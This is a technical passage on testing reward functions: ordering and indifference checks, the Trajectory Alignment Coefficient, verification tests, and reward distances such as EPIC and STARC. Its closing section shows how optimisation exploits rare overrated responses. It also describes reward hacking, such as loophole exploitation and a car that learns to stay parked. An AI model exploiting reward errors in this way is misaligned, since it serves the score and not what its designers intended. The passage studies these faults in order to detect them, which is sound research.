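A designer might defend a mild crash penalty because the car has to keep driving in order to learn. Early in training, it may crash on half its trips. With a return of 10 for a safe trip and −50 for a crash, driving is then worth 5 − 25 = −20 on average, so the car gets a higher return by staying parked. If it learns to do that, it never gets the practice it needs to drive safely. A penalty strict enough for real roads would make this problem much worse.

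Knox and colleagues reply that the right amount of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. A penalty that suits a car that drives badly is too low for one that drives better, so it would have to rise during training. But the reward function describes the task, which doesn't change as the car improves. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or fixing the true penalty in advance and training with a lower one that gradually rises to it. The reward function to test is the one with the true penalty, which is in use by the end of training.

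The reply explains why using mild penalties in training doesn't justify a mild penalty in the final reward, but it is a proposal with no experimental support. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that cars can learn from reward functions that pass these checks. The problem is smaller for language models, because developers start from an already capable policy.

### The other checks

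The remaining six checks examine how a designer built the reward function and what it leaves out. Only one of them needs a trained policy.

| Check | What to look for | Needs a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a method, such as staying in the middle of the lane, instead of for results | No |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward, such as driving in circles to collect progress payments | Yes |
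| Missing attributes | Results that matter to people but not to the reward, such as passenger comfort | No |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same result, such as collision damage and repair costs | No |
| Trial-and-error design | A designer who adjusted the reward until one algorithm behaved well | No, though the designer will have trained several |
| Incomplete description | A missing discount factor, time step or rule for ending the task | No |

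Knox and colleagues treat shaping and loopholes as definite faults, like a failure of the ordering or indifference test, and the last four rows as warnings. Shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Some forms provably leave preferences unchanged, but a designer has to choose them deliberately. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these closely, and none discussed whether its shaping was safe. All eight research teams that described their design process used trial and error, as did 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts in a survey Knox reports.

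Several of these checks require a list of the terms in the reward, which a neural network doesn't provide. A developer can still look for missing attributes by changing one feature of a trajectory at a time. If a smooth drive and an otherwise identical drive with hard braking get the same return, the network doesn't account for comfort. A developer can also find some loopholes before training by comparing a trajectory that exploits a suspected loophole with a minimally edited version that doesn't.

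### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues combine many ordering tests into one number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories or gambles, and the developer calculates how the reward function ranks the same pairs by expected return. Let P be the number of pairs that both rank the same way and Q the number that they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and Y₀ those that tie only for the person. Then

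TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

This is a standard measure of agreement between rankings, Kendall's tau-b. It equals 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the driving example, a cautious passenger ranks success first, then staying parked, then the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, and a certain crash last. These four options form six pairs. With a crash return of −50, the reward function reverses only the ranking of the gamble and parking, so the TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Harsher crash returns change the result:

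| Crash return | Value of the gamble | Pairs that agree / disagree / tie | TAC | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5 / 1 / 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| −90 | 0 | 5 / 0 / 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| −100 | −1 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| −500 | −41 | 6 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Reversing the sign of every return in the first row gives a TAC of −0.67. An axiom check can't detect this fault. TAC is undefined for a function that gives every option the same score, because the formula becomes 0/0.

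The last two rows have the same TAC but imply different risk tolerances. Adding a gamble with a 95% chance of success would distinguish them, because its expected return is 4.5 with a crash return of −100 and −15.5 with a crash return of −500. A developer who cares about risk should therefore include gambles with several success probabilities.

The TAC also gives every pair the same weight. Twelve trajectories form 66 pairs, and reversing one pair lowers the TAC only from 1 to 0.97, even if that pair is the crash and the parked car. Some pairs are important enough that the reward function should have to rank them correctly regardless of its TAC.

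### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the TAC with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert ranking of 12 trajectories and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. The functions appeared alone in one condition, with their TACs in another, and with their TACs and a chart comparing the rankings in a third.

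Participants picked the reward function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the TAC, 93% with it, and 95% with both the TAC and the chart. Their average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without the TAC to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with both. They also finished faster, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, and the time didn't include producing the expert ranking.

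The choices in the study were easier than most real ones. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, agents trained on the worse function scored below 2 on average, compared with about 96 for the best possible policy. The "expert" ranking also came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error. The study therefore shows that the TAC helps people reject very bad reward functions, but not that it helps them choose between good ones.

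In a harder task from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Everyone could see the returns for 15 pairs of trajectories that an expert had compared, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on those six participants' final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

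The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The standard error in the group of five was also 20 percentage points. Because success rates must fall between 0 and 100%, these figures are possible only if one person's function succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's function had succeeded as often, the group's average would have doubled.

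Participants still needed more than 40 adjustments each, so Muslimani and colleagues also turned the TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC. It replaces each count of +1 or −1 with tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))), where τ₁ is the trajectory the person preferred. This function changes smoothly with the returns, so a network can learn from it, and it approaches the original count as α grows. In that limit, if the choices contain no errors and the network can represent them, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every training pair correctly. A developer who trains on the TAC needs new pairs for the test, because a high TAC on the training pairs no longer validates the reward function.

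Learned reward functions vary widely on this measure. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares five learning methods on three simulated control tasks, using each task's own reward as the reference. The TAC ranges from −0.01 to 0.88, and no method is best on all three tasks.

### How many comparisons a test needs

In Hungry-Thirsty, a few trajectories were enough to rank reward functions much as a far larger sample did. Muslimani and colleagues calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions with 1,200 trajectories and again with smaller samples. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average Kendall's tau correlation of 0.83 with the full scores, which means that the two sets of scores put about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100.

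*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which a language model writes reward functions for a racing game from a short description of the goal, such as winning races with good sportsmanship. In each round, the model writes ten functions, and the system keeps the five with the highest TAC and trains an agent on each. A second model, which can read video and driving data, then compares the five agents in pairs, producing ten new preferences for the next round's filter. Filtering before training is attractive because a full run takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

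After four rounds, the final agents met the standards for collisions and staying on the track in all ten runs of the system. In three runs, they finished higher on average than GT Sophy, an existing agent with superhuman skill. The filter probably contributed little to these results. When Ma and colleagues tested it separately, the TAC needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing at predicting which agents the video model would prefer. The filter had none in the first round and only 30 by the fourth.

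A simple calculation supports this. A reward function that agrees with 75% of all preferences has a true TAC of 0.5. With 10 independent comparisons, the standard error of the estimated TAC is 0.27, so a good function can easily rank below a mediocre one. The standard error falls to 0.16 with 30 comparisons and 0.09 with 100.

### Learning rewards from imagined trajectories

Recording varied trajectories, including bad ones, can be expensive or dangerous. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, published a method that asks about imagined trajectories instead. It has two stages:

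1. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a few measurable features and a plausible range for each. For pandemic policy, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown.
2. The method draws a total for each feature at random from its range, and treats the list of totals as a trajectory. It repeatedly selects an informative pair, asks which is better, and fits a weight to each feature.

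A typical question is whether a long, strict lockdown with few critical cases is better than looser rules with more. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. To find an informative pair, the method looks for one on which reward functions that fit the earlier answers still disagree.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in simulators for pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. Each simulator had two reference reward functions, and the TAC measured agreement with them on 500 simulated trajectories. In one experiment, a language model answered the questions after reading a realistic description of the stakeholder's goals. For insulin treatment, the learned rewards had TACs of 0.85 and 0.89, compared with 0.27 and 0.79 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. The method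 also did better in most other settings, but it did worse on one of the two traffic goals.

In another experiment, the answers came from the reference reward functions. These couldn't score imagined trajectories directly, so the researchers fitted a substitute that could, using the same 500 trajectories on which they later measured the TAC. The results are therefore less independent than those based on answers from a language model.

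No human answered the questions. Many imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge them sensibly. If they can, a developer could use the same kind of question to test an existing reward function that can score a list of totals. A network that takes every state of a trajectory as input can't score totals alone, so the developer would first have to construct a full trajectory with those totals.

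### Choosing scenarios and reference answers

For an indifference test, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing a certain outcome, usually the result of doing nothing, with a risky choice that could lead to a better or a worse outcome. In a video game, for example, the player might finish the level now, or collect more points first and risk running out of time.

Good scenarios test the assumptions built into the reward. Suppose a taxi's reward is the share of the route it completes. Staying put is then worth 0, stopping halfway 0.5 and arriving 1, so stopping halfway has the same expected reward as an even chance of arriving or never leaving. Knox and colleagues would much rather have a taxi service that cancels half its trips than one that always drops them off halfway. Comparing the gamble with the halfway stop reveals this problem, which ranking the three sure outcomes might not.

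Muslimani and colleagues recommend computing a TAC from trajectories with clearly different behaviour, because a test confined to one kind of situation can miss faults elsewhere. They took theirs from partly trained agents, four each of low, medium and high quality. Human demonstrations would also work. Both options in a pair should start from the same situation. Otherwise, adding reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still change the TAC.

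For the ordering test, the safest reference answers come from pairs on which all stakeholders agree. For risk, they can come from accident statistics, which show the risks a society tolerates, from laws that forbid certain risks, or from the prices governments put on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so a reward function in dollars that follows this standard should treat a one-in-a-million risk of death as a cost of $11.60.

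When individuals provide the answers, a developer can narrow down each person's indifference point by offering a series of choices instead of asking for a probability. A passenger who refuses a 90% chance of success but accepts 99% has an indifference point between the two. Each question should state the probabilities, so that differences in how people estimate the danger aren't mistaken for differences in their attitude to risk.

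An AI judge can answer many more questions than people can, but the developer should compare its answers with theirs first. In the racing game, the video model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 79% of the time. Disagreement between people limits how high the TAC can go. A reward function that matched one human judge perfectly would have a TAC of about 0.57 when tested on another's answers.

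### When the reward scores text

The ordering test carries over easily to a reward model for text. The developer picks two responses to the same prompt, chosen so that everyone agrees which is better, and checks whether the better one scores higher. The prompt has to be the same because the training data determine only the differences between scores within a prompt, so a difference across prompts may mean nothing.

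The scores also have no natural unit. Knox points out in his slides that what developers call a reward function in language-model training isn't one in the usual sense. A return can be a travel time or a probability of winning, but a score of 3 for an essay has no such interpretation. The score can't be converted into something like kilometres per collision, although the indifference point still has a meaning.

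For example, suppose a reward model gives a system −2 for answering a medical question wrongly, 0 for admitting that it doesn't know, and 1 for answering correctly. Then p = (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training rewards the language model for answering whenever it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The developer can compare this threshold with the one that doctors consider acceptable.

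The threshold probably doesn't reflect anyone's view of risk. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores mean that raters chose the admission over the wrong answer 88% of the time and the correct answer over the admission 73% of the time. If they had chosen the admission over the wrong answer 95% of the time, the wrong answer's score would be about −3 and the threshold would rise to 75%, even though nobody had asked them how much risk was acceptable.

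Strict thresholds are especially hard to learn this way. A threshold of 90% requires a score of −9 for the wrong answer, so raters would choose that answer over the admission only about once in 8,000 comparisons. That is too rare to measure with an ordinary dataset. It is more practical to ask people directly whether they prefer a system that gives the right answer 90% of the time and a wrong one otherwise, or a system that admits it doesn't know.

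The developer should compare their answers with the average score of the separate responses, which training maximises, and not with the model's score for a sentence describing the gamble.

The threshold also depends on wording. In the medical example, rewording the admission so that its score rises from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 67% to 83%. A developer should therefore calculate the indifference point for several wordings of each response and report the range.

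## Tests that come with a guarantee

A TAC of 1 on a hundred pairs shows only that a reward function ranks those pairs correctly, because a flexible enough function can pass any finite test and still rank everything else wrongly. A finite test can prove a reward function correct only if the tester knows enough about the function's form for some answers to determine the rest. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) studies when this is possible. Its goal is something like a driving test for robots, in which a short set of questions shows whether a robot that maximises its own reward also does what is best according to the tester's reward function.

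### Questions that narrow down the weights

Suppose every reward function under consideration is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. The return of a trajectory is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Write w for the list of weights and Φ(A) for the feature totals of trajectory A. Ranking A above B requires

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

Each preference of this kind rules out half the space of possible weights. Several preferences together leave a wedge-shaped region. A reward function passes the test if its weights lie inside this region.

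Suppose a car's reward is a weighted sum of kilometres driven and number of crashes, with weights w₁ and w₂. The car can stay parked, drive 10 km slowly and safely, or drive fast. A fast trip covers 20 km with probability 90% and otherwise ends in a crash after 10 km, so on average it covers 19 km and involves 0.1 crashes. The tester likes the slow trip best. Ranking it above parking requires 10w₁ > 0, and ranking it above the fast trip requires 10w₁ > 19w₁ + 0.1w₂, or w₂ < −90w₁. Infinitely many weights meet both conditions, but all of them make the slow trip the best option, so two questions are enough to determine what a car that maximises expected return will do here.

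Some questions are redundant. For example, ranking the slow trip above a crash after 5 km requires w₂ < 5w₁, which already follows from the other two conditions. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find such questions, removing a question if no weights could violate its condition while meeting all the others.

The test doesn't determine the whole ranking. The weights (1, −100) and (1, −1000) both pass, but the fast trip is worth 9 under the first and −81 under the second, so it ranks above parking under the first and below it under the second. This difference matters only if training doesn't reach the best policy.

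For tasks with many steps, Brown and colleagues compare the best action in each state with every worse one, assuming the robot follows the tester's best policy afterwards. They prove that if a reward function ranks the best action strictly higher in every comparison, all its optimal policies are also optimal for the tester.

The proof has a gap when actions tie. Suppose a car can stop, which is worth 1 to the tester, or go on to a fork where turning left and turning right are each worth 0.9. The tester's policy turns left there. Another reward function assigns 1 to stopping, −10 to turning left and 10 to turning right. The test compares stopping with going on and turning left, so this function passes. But a car that maximises it goes on and turns right, which the tester likes less than stopping. The result holds if every state has a single best action, or if tied actions lead to the same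 feature totals.

The number of questions also depends on what the tester can observe. If a reward function has k features, k well-chosen reward values are enough to recover its weights by solving linear equations. If the tester can only watch a policy's actions, no finite number of observations guarantees that the policy is optimal, because a policy that acts at random may happen to choose the best action every time.

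### A test with two environments

Brown and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require known features. The tester needs a reference reward R for every state and the freedom to build new environments. The test compares every state with a gamble between the best and the worst state:

1. Rescale the reference reward so that the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1, using v(s) = (R(s) − min R)/(max R − min R).
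2. Choose ε, the largest acceptable loss of return on this scale, and set δ = ε(1−γ)/2.
3. Build an environment in which the robot has two actions in every state s except the best and the worst. One action keeps it in s forever. The other sends it permanently to the best state with probability v(s) − δ, and to the worst state otherwise.
4. Build a second environment that differs only in the probability of reaching the best state, which is now v(s) + δ. In both environments, replace any probability below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1.
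5. Obtain the robot's complete policy in both environments. The robot passes if it stays in every state in the low-probability environment and gambles in every state in the high-probability one.

A robot that maximises its reward stays only if the state is worth at least as much to it as the gamble, and gambles only if the reverse is true. If the robot passes, its indifference point for each state is therefore within δ of the tester's. An error of at most δ per step changes the return of any policy by at most δ/(1−γ), which is ε/2. At worst, the robot overrates its own policy by ε/2 and underrates the tester's best policy by ε/2, so its policy falls short of the tester's best by at most ε.

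Suppose a robot can end up in one of three states: crashed, parked or arrived. Their rewards are −50, 0 and 10, and each reward repeats at every step. The rescaled values are 0, 5/6 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the rescaled return can't exceed 10, so with ε = 1 the robot may lose up to a tenth of that maximum. This gives δ = 0.05. Only the parked state requires a decision. Its gamble leads to arrival with probability 78.3% in one environment and 88.3% in the other.

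| Robot's rewards (crash, parked, arrival) | At 78.3% | At 88.3% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50, 0, 10 | stays | gambles | passes |
| −60, 0, 10 | stays | gambles | passes |
| −20, 0, 10 | gambles | gambles | fails |
| −500, 0, 10 | stays | stays | fails |
| 50, 0, −10 | gambles | stays | fails |

An axiom check would pass every row.

Brown and colleagues describe this as a test with two queries, but each returns a complete policy, so with a million states the tester has to examine about two million decisions. The proof also excludes constant rewards, under which every action is equally good and a robot could pass by luck. The theorem is presented as covering environments with other discount factors, but δ depends on γ. With δ = 0.05, the largest possible loss is 1 at γ = 0.9 but 10 at γ = 0.99, so the tester should set δ for the highest discount factor the robot will face.

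### How the tests performed

One experiment used a small grid world with a goal worth 50, ordinary ground worth −1 per step and water worth −50. Two preference questions were enough to verify any robot that met the assumptions: whether it preferred reaching the goal to more walking, and whether it preferred walking to entering the water. In randomly generated grid worlds, tests based on a robot's weights or preferences caught every misaligned robot, as the theory predicts. Tests based only on which action a robot would take sometimes passed misaligned ones.

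Brown and colleagues then worked without a known reference reward. In a driving simulator, an algorithm asked a simulated person to compare trajectories and built a test from the answers. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them used only 6 of the 100 available questions. Results improved little beyond 50 answers. The study judged correctness by agreement with the simulated person on a larger pool of comparisons, not by the behaviour of a trained policy.

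In a pilot study the researchers answered the questions themselves, and accuracy peaked at 72%. Guessing would score about 50%, since they chose roughly half of the reward functions to be aligned and half misaligned. They judged alignment by looking at an optimal trajectory for each reward function, which they call unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable policy rarely reaches. Human error is a serious problem for this kind of test because a single wrong answer can exclude the correct weights. Leaving out questions with nearly equal options helped at first, but leaving out too many let misaligned reward functions pass.

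The assumptions behind the guarantee mostly fail for a neural reward model that scores text:

| Assumption | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| The tester and the reward function share known features | The last layer of the network is often a weighted sum of features, but people have no weights for those features, and other networks learn different ones |
| The tester has a reference reward | Developers train a reward model because they have no such function |
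| The trained system maximises its reward | Training only approximates the optimum, and the KL penalty leaves some probability on every response the starting policy could give |
| The tester can build any environment | The gambles require the best and worst of all possible texts, and a decision for every text in between |

Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can supply the features, and that a test may still be useful if a weighted sum of those features only approximates the person's reward. But the exact guarantee no longer applies in that case. Shared features are realistic when two reward models add different last layers to the same frozen network, because a developer can then compare the weights directly.

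### Changes that leave preferences intact

Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still express the same preferences. The two-environment test needs no correction for this because it uses only behaviour. A test that uses the rewards directly must ignore such differences, or it will reject correct functions.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one harmless change. Another is potential-based shaping, which designers use to give a learning system more frequent feedback. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

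r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because the potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the task never ends, γ < 1, and Φ is bounded, then γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. The returns of all trajectories that start at s₀ therefore change by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking stays the same.

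The potential of a task's final state has to be zero. Suppose a designer rewards progress without discounting, using a potential of 120 times the share of the route completed. A car that crashes halfway then gains 60 points, which raises its return from −50 to 10 and ranks it above the parked car. If the potential drops to zero at the end of the trip, the car loses those 60 points when it crashes, and its return is −50 again.

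Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any other added term changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports. In a single fixed environment, more terms can be added without changing the best policies. Suppose a car can park, for a reward of 0, or set off, in which case it arrives 90% of the time and crashes otherwise. One reward function gives 10 for arriving and −50 for crashing, and another gives 4 for either. Setting off averages 4 under both, so they rank all policies the same way. If the chance of arrival falls to 80%, setting off averages −2 under the first function and 4 under the second. The first now ranks setting off below parking, while the second still ranks it above.

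Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this change S′-redistribution in *STARC*. They state that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

A distance between reward functions should be zero when they imply the same preferences and small when using one in place of the other does little harm. Subtracting their values doesn't give such a distance. Doubling a reward function can move it far from the original without changing any preference. If its values are tiny, negating it reverses every preference but moves it only slightly.

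Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step removes shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws. Any potential added to R cancels out of this expression. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two transformed functions over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect opposition. A distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

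Suppose a developer trains on R_B although the true reward is R_A. If both possible policies are optimal for their own rewards, Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss of true return is at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1−γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant K reflects coverage, since neither optimal policy may make any transition more than K times as likely as it is in the sample.

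The bound can be very loose. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform sample, K can be as high as 100² × 4 = 40,000. If γ = 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and ‖R_A‖₂ = 1, the bound is 6.4 million times D. No policy can lose more than 20 in this task, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 3 in a million. A sample closer to the policies' behavior gives a smaller K, but nobody knows that behavior before training.

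Another problem with using EPIC on learned rewards is that it draws states independently, so it evaluates transitions that can't occur, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. The reward network wasn't trained on such transitions, so its outputs for them are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. DARD uses the same kind of formula and the same correlation as EPIC, but draws the next states from a model of the environment, which keeps most of the transitions realistic.

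Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm. A policy trained with a reward function fitted to numerical labels had an average return of 82, while one trained with a function fitted to preferences had a return of only 33. EPIC wrongly rated the preference-based function as closer to the true reward (0.165 versus 0.182), while DARD correctly rated it as farther away (0.064 versus 0.050). But the size of a DARD distance is hard to interpret. The robot-arm function at 0.064 led to a return 60% lower than that of the better function, while a function at 0.110 in a navigation task led to a return only 10% below that of its counterpart. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound for DARD, and they warn that noise can dominate the result when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards.

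STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version fixes any policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and lets V(s) be the expected return of following π from state s. It then does three things:

1. Replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. This measures how much better action a is than following π, and removes both shaping and S′-redistribution.
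2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scaling.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

In a one-step version of the driving example, a policy chooses the probabilities of arriving, parking and crashing, and π gives each a third. The returns 10, 0 and −50 average −13.3, so subtracting the average gives 23.3, 13.3 and −36.7. Dividing by the length of this vector, 45.5, gives 0.51, 0.29 and −0.81. The table compares these numbers with those of other reward functions. The last column gives the largest loss, measured by the original returns, from choosing one lottery over a better one when the other function ranks the chosen lottery at least as high.

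| Other reward function | Distance | Largest loss, as a share of the range from −50 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every return doubled | 0 | 0% |
| Crash return of −500 | 0.14 | 15% |
| Crash return of −5 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Every sign reversed | 2 | 100% |

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any finite environment, the distance between R_A and R_B bounds the worst-case loss from above and below. Loss is measured under R_A, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns. If R_B ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing the first over the second loses at most a constant times the distance. This upper bound covers every pair of policies, so it also applies when training stops before the optimum. The lower bound means that when the distance is large, some choice consistent with R_B's ranking causes a large loss. EPIC has neither guarantee, partly because its bound depends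 on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for this version of STARC. A better choice of measure in steps 2 and 3 raised STARC's correlation to 0.87.

Exact calculation is practical only in small environments. When Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from samples on a simulated robot arm, a reward function and a shaped copy of it came out 0.90 apart, although the true distance is 0. Sampling noise always raises the estimate when the true distance is 0. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, but a developer couldn't get a useful guarantee by putting them into the bound. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) covers the further difficulty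 of datasets that contain only a few of the possible transitions.

### The missing reference

All three distances compare one reward function with another, so a developer can use them to validate a learned function only if the true reward is known. A developer who already has the true reward has little reason to learn a substitute. The distances are therefore most useful for benchmarks, where researchers know the true reward and want to know which learning method recovers it. Muslimani and colleagues raise this objection to EPIC and DARD, and base the TAC on human rankings instead. The TAC therefore needs no reference reward, but it lacks the regret bound.

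Gleave and colleagues suggest two substitutes. The first is a proxy reward fitted to a very large human dataset. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned function is within 0.1 of the proxy, the learned function is within 0.15 of the true reward, but the 0.05 is hard to establish. The second is to train many reward models with different methods or data and look for clusters, on the grounds that a result reached by several methods is more likely to be correct. This fails when the models share a source of error. If a developer swaps the chosen and rejected columns in a dataset used to train all the models, they will agree closely but have the wrong sign.

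The distances are simple for a reward model that scores whole responses. Each prompt is a starting state and the task ends after one step, so shaping can only add the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt. To compare two models, a developer can remove this constant by subtracting each prompt's average score, then rescale the two sets of scores and correlate them.

However, rescaling removes differences in scale that matter under the KL penalty. Two reward models at distance zero can therefore train very different policies unless the developer adjusts β to match their scales.

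Coverage is also harder to achieve with text. Developers would naturally compare the models on responses sampled from the starting policy. If training makes some response a million times as likely as it was under that policy, a bound like EPIC's needs a K of at least a million, so it would allow a large loss even if the measured distance were tiny.

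## What a passed test leaves open once the reward is optimised

A test covers responses that somebody chose or drew at random. Training then moves probability towards the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. A reward model can therefore score almost every response correctly and still lead to a bad policy.

### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally likely under the starting policy. For 999 of them, the true reward and the learned reward are both 1. The last response has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 2. The mean absolute error is 2/1,000, or 0.002. A developer who draws 300 responses at random and compares their scores with people's judgements has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of never drawing the bad one.

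The penalised optimum gives each response a weight of exp(r/β). At β = 0.1 the bad response has weight e²⁰ and each of the others has e¹⁰, so the bad response gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999) of the probability, or 96%. A weaker or stronger penalty changes the result sharply:

| β | Probability of the bad response | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
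| 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

If the reward model misjudged 1% of responses, it would pass 300 random tests in a row only 5% of the time. The 300 passes therefore still let the developer conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%, and the real rate is 0.1%. But that bound applies to responses drawn from the starting policy, and training at β = 0.1 made the bad response more than 950 times as likely.

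As a bad response becomes rarer, the number of random tests needed to find it grows in proportion to its rarity, but the reward error needed for training to exploit it grows only logarithmically. If the response has a starting probability of one in a billion, the developer would need about 700 million random tests for an even chance of drawing it. At β = 0.1, training would raise its probability to one half if its learned reward exceeded that of the others by β · log(10⁹), or about 2.1.

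The direction of the error matters too. If the odd response had a true reward of 2 and a learned reward of 0, the mean absolute error would still be 0.002. The trained policy would avoid that response, even though it is the best one, but the average true reward would stay at about 1.

### When low error guarantees low regret

Let ε be the mean absolute error on the test distribution D, and let D_min be the probability of the rarest response under D. Without a penalty, training that reaches the optimum picks the response ŷ with the highest learned reward r̂. The best response, y*, has the highest true reward r. Because r̂(ŷ) is at least r̂(y*), the regret is at most the sum of the two errors:

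r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ |r(y*) − r̂(y*)| + |r̂(ŷ) − r(ŷ)| ≤ ε/D_min.

The last step holds because ε weights each error by at least D_min. In the example, the bound is 0.002/0.001 = 2, and the actual regret is 1.

So if the developer fixes a test distribution that includes every response, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But if the developer first fixes an acceptable error, however small, there is always a test distribution on which a reward model can meet it and still cause high regret, because the response it overrates can be rare enough to barely affect the measured error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*.

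The guarantee can't be achieved in practice for text. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can write more than 10⁴⁶⁹ different responses of 100 fragments each, so D_min is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. The error would have to be about that small for the guarantee to hold.

The KL penalty gives a different guarantee, which doesn't depend on the rarest response. Let Δ be the largest gap between any two scores in either reward function. The penalised optimum can't make any response more than exp(Δ/β) times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the developer measures ε on samples from that policy, the same argument as before shows that the penalised objective, scored with the true reward, falls short of its best value by at most

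2ε · exp(Δ/β).

In the example, Δ = 1, so the bound is 0.03 at β = 0.5, which is useful, but 88 at β = 0.1, which is uninformative. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with β = 0.05. At that value, scores that span only 2 points give a factor of e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound also assumes that the test responses come from the starting policy. If they come from other models, a response that the policy often gives may be almost absent from the test.

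A passed test is more informative under best-of-n sampling, a simpler method of optimisation that draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. The returned response must be one of the n draws, so any kind of error becomes at most n times as frequent. After 300 passes, the developer can say with 95% confidence that best-of-4 returns a wrongly scored response less than about 4% of the time. In the example, best-of-16 returns the bad response 1.6% of the time.

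### Noise and exploitable errors

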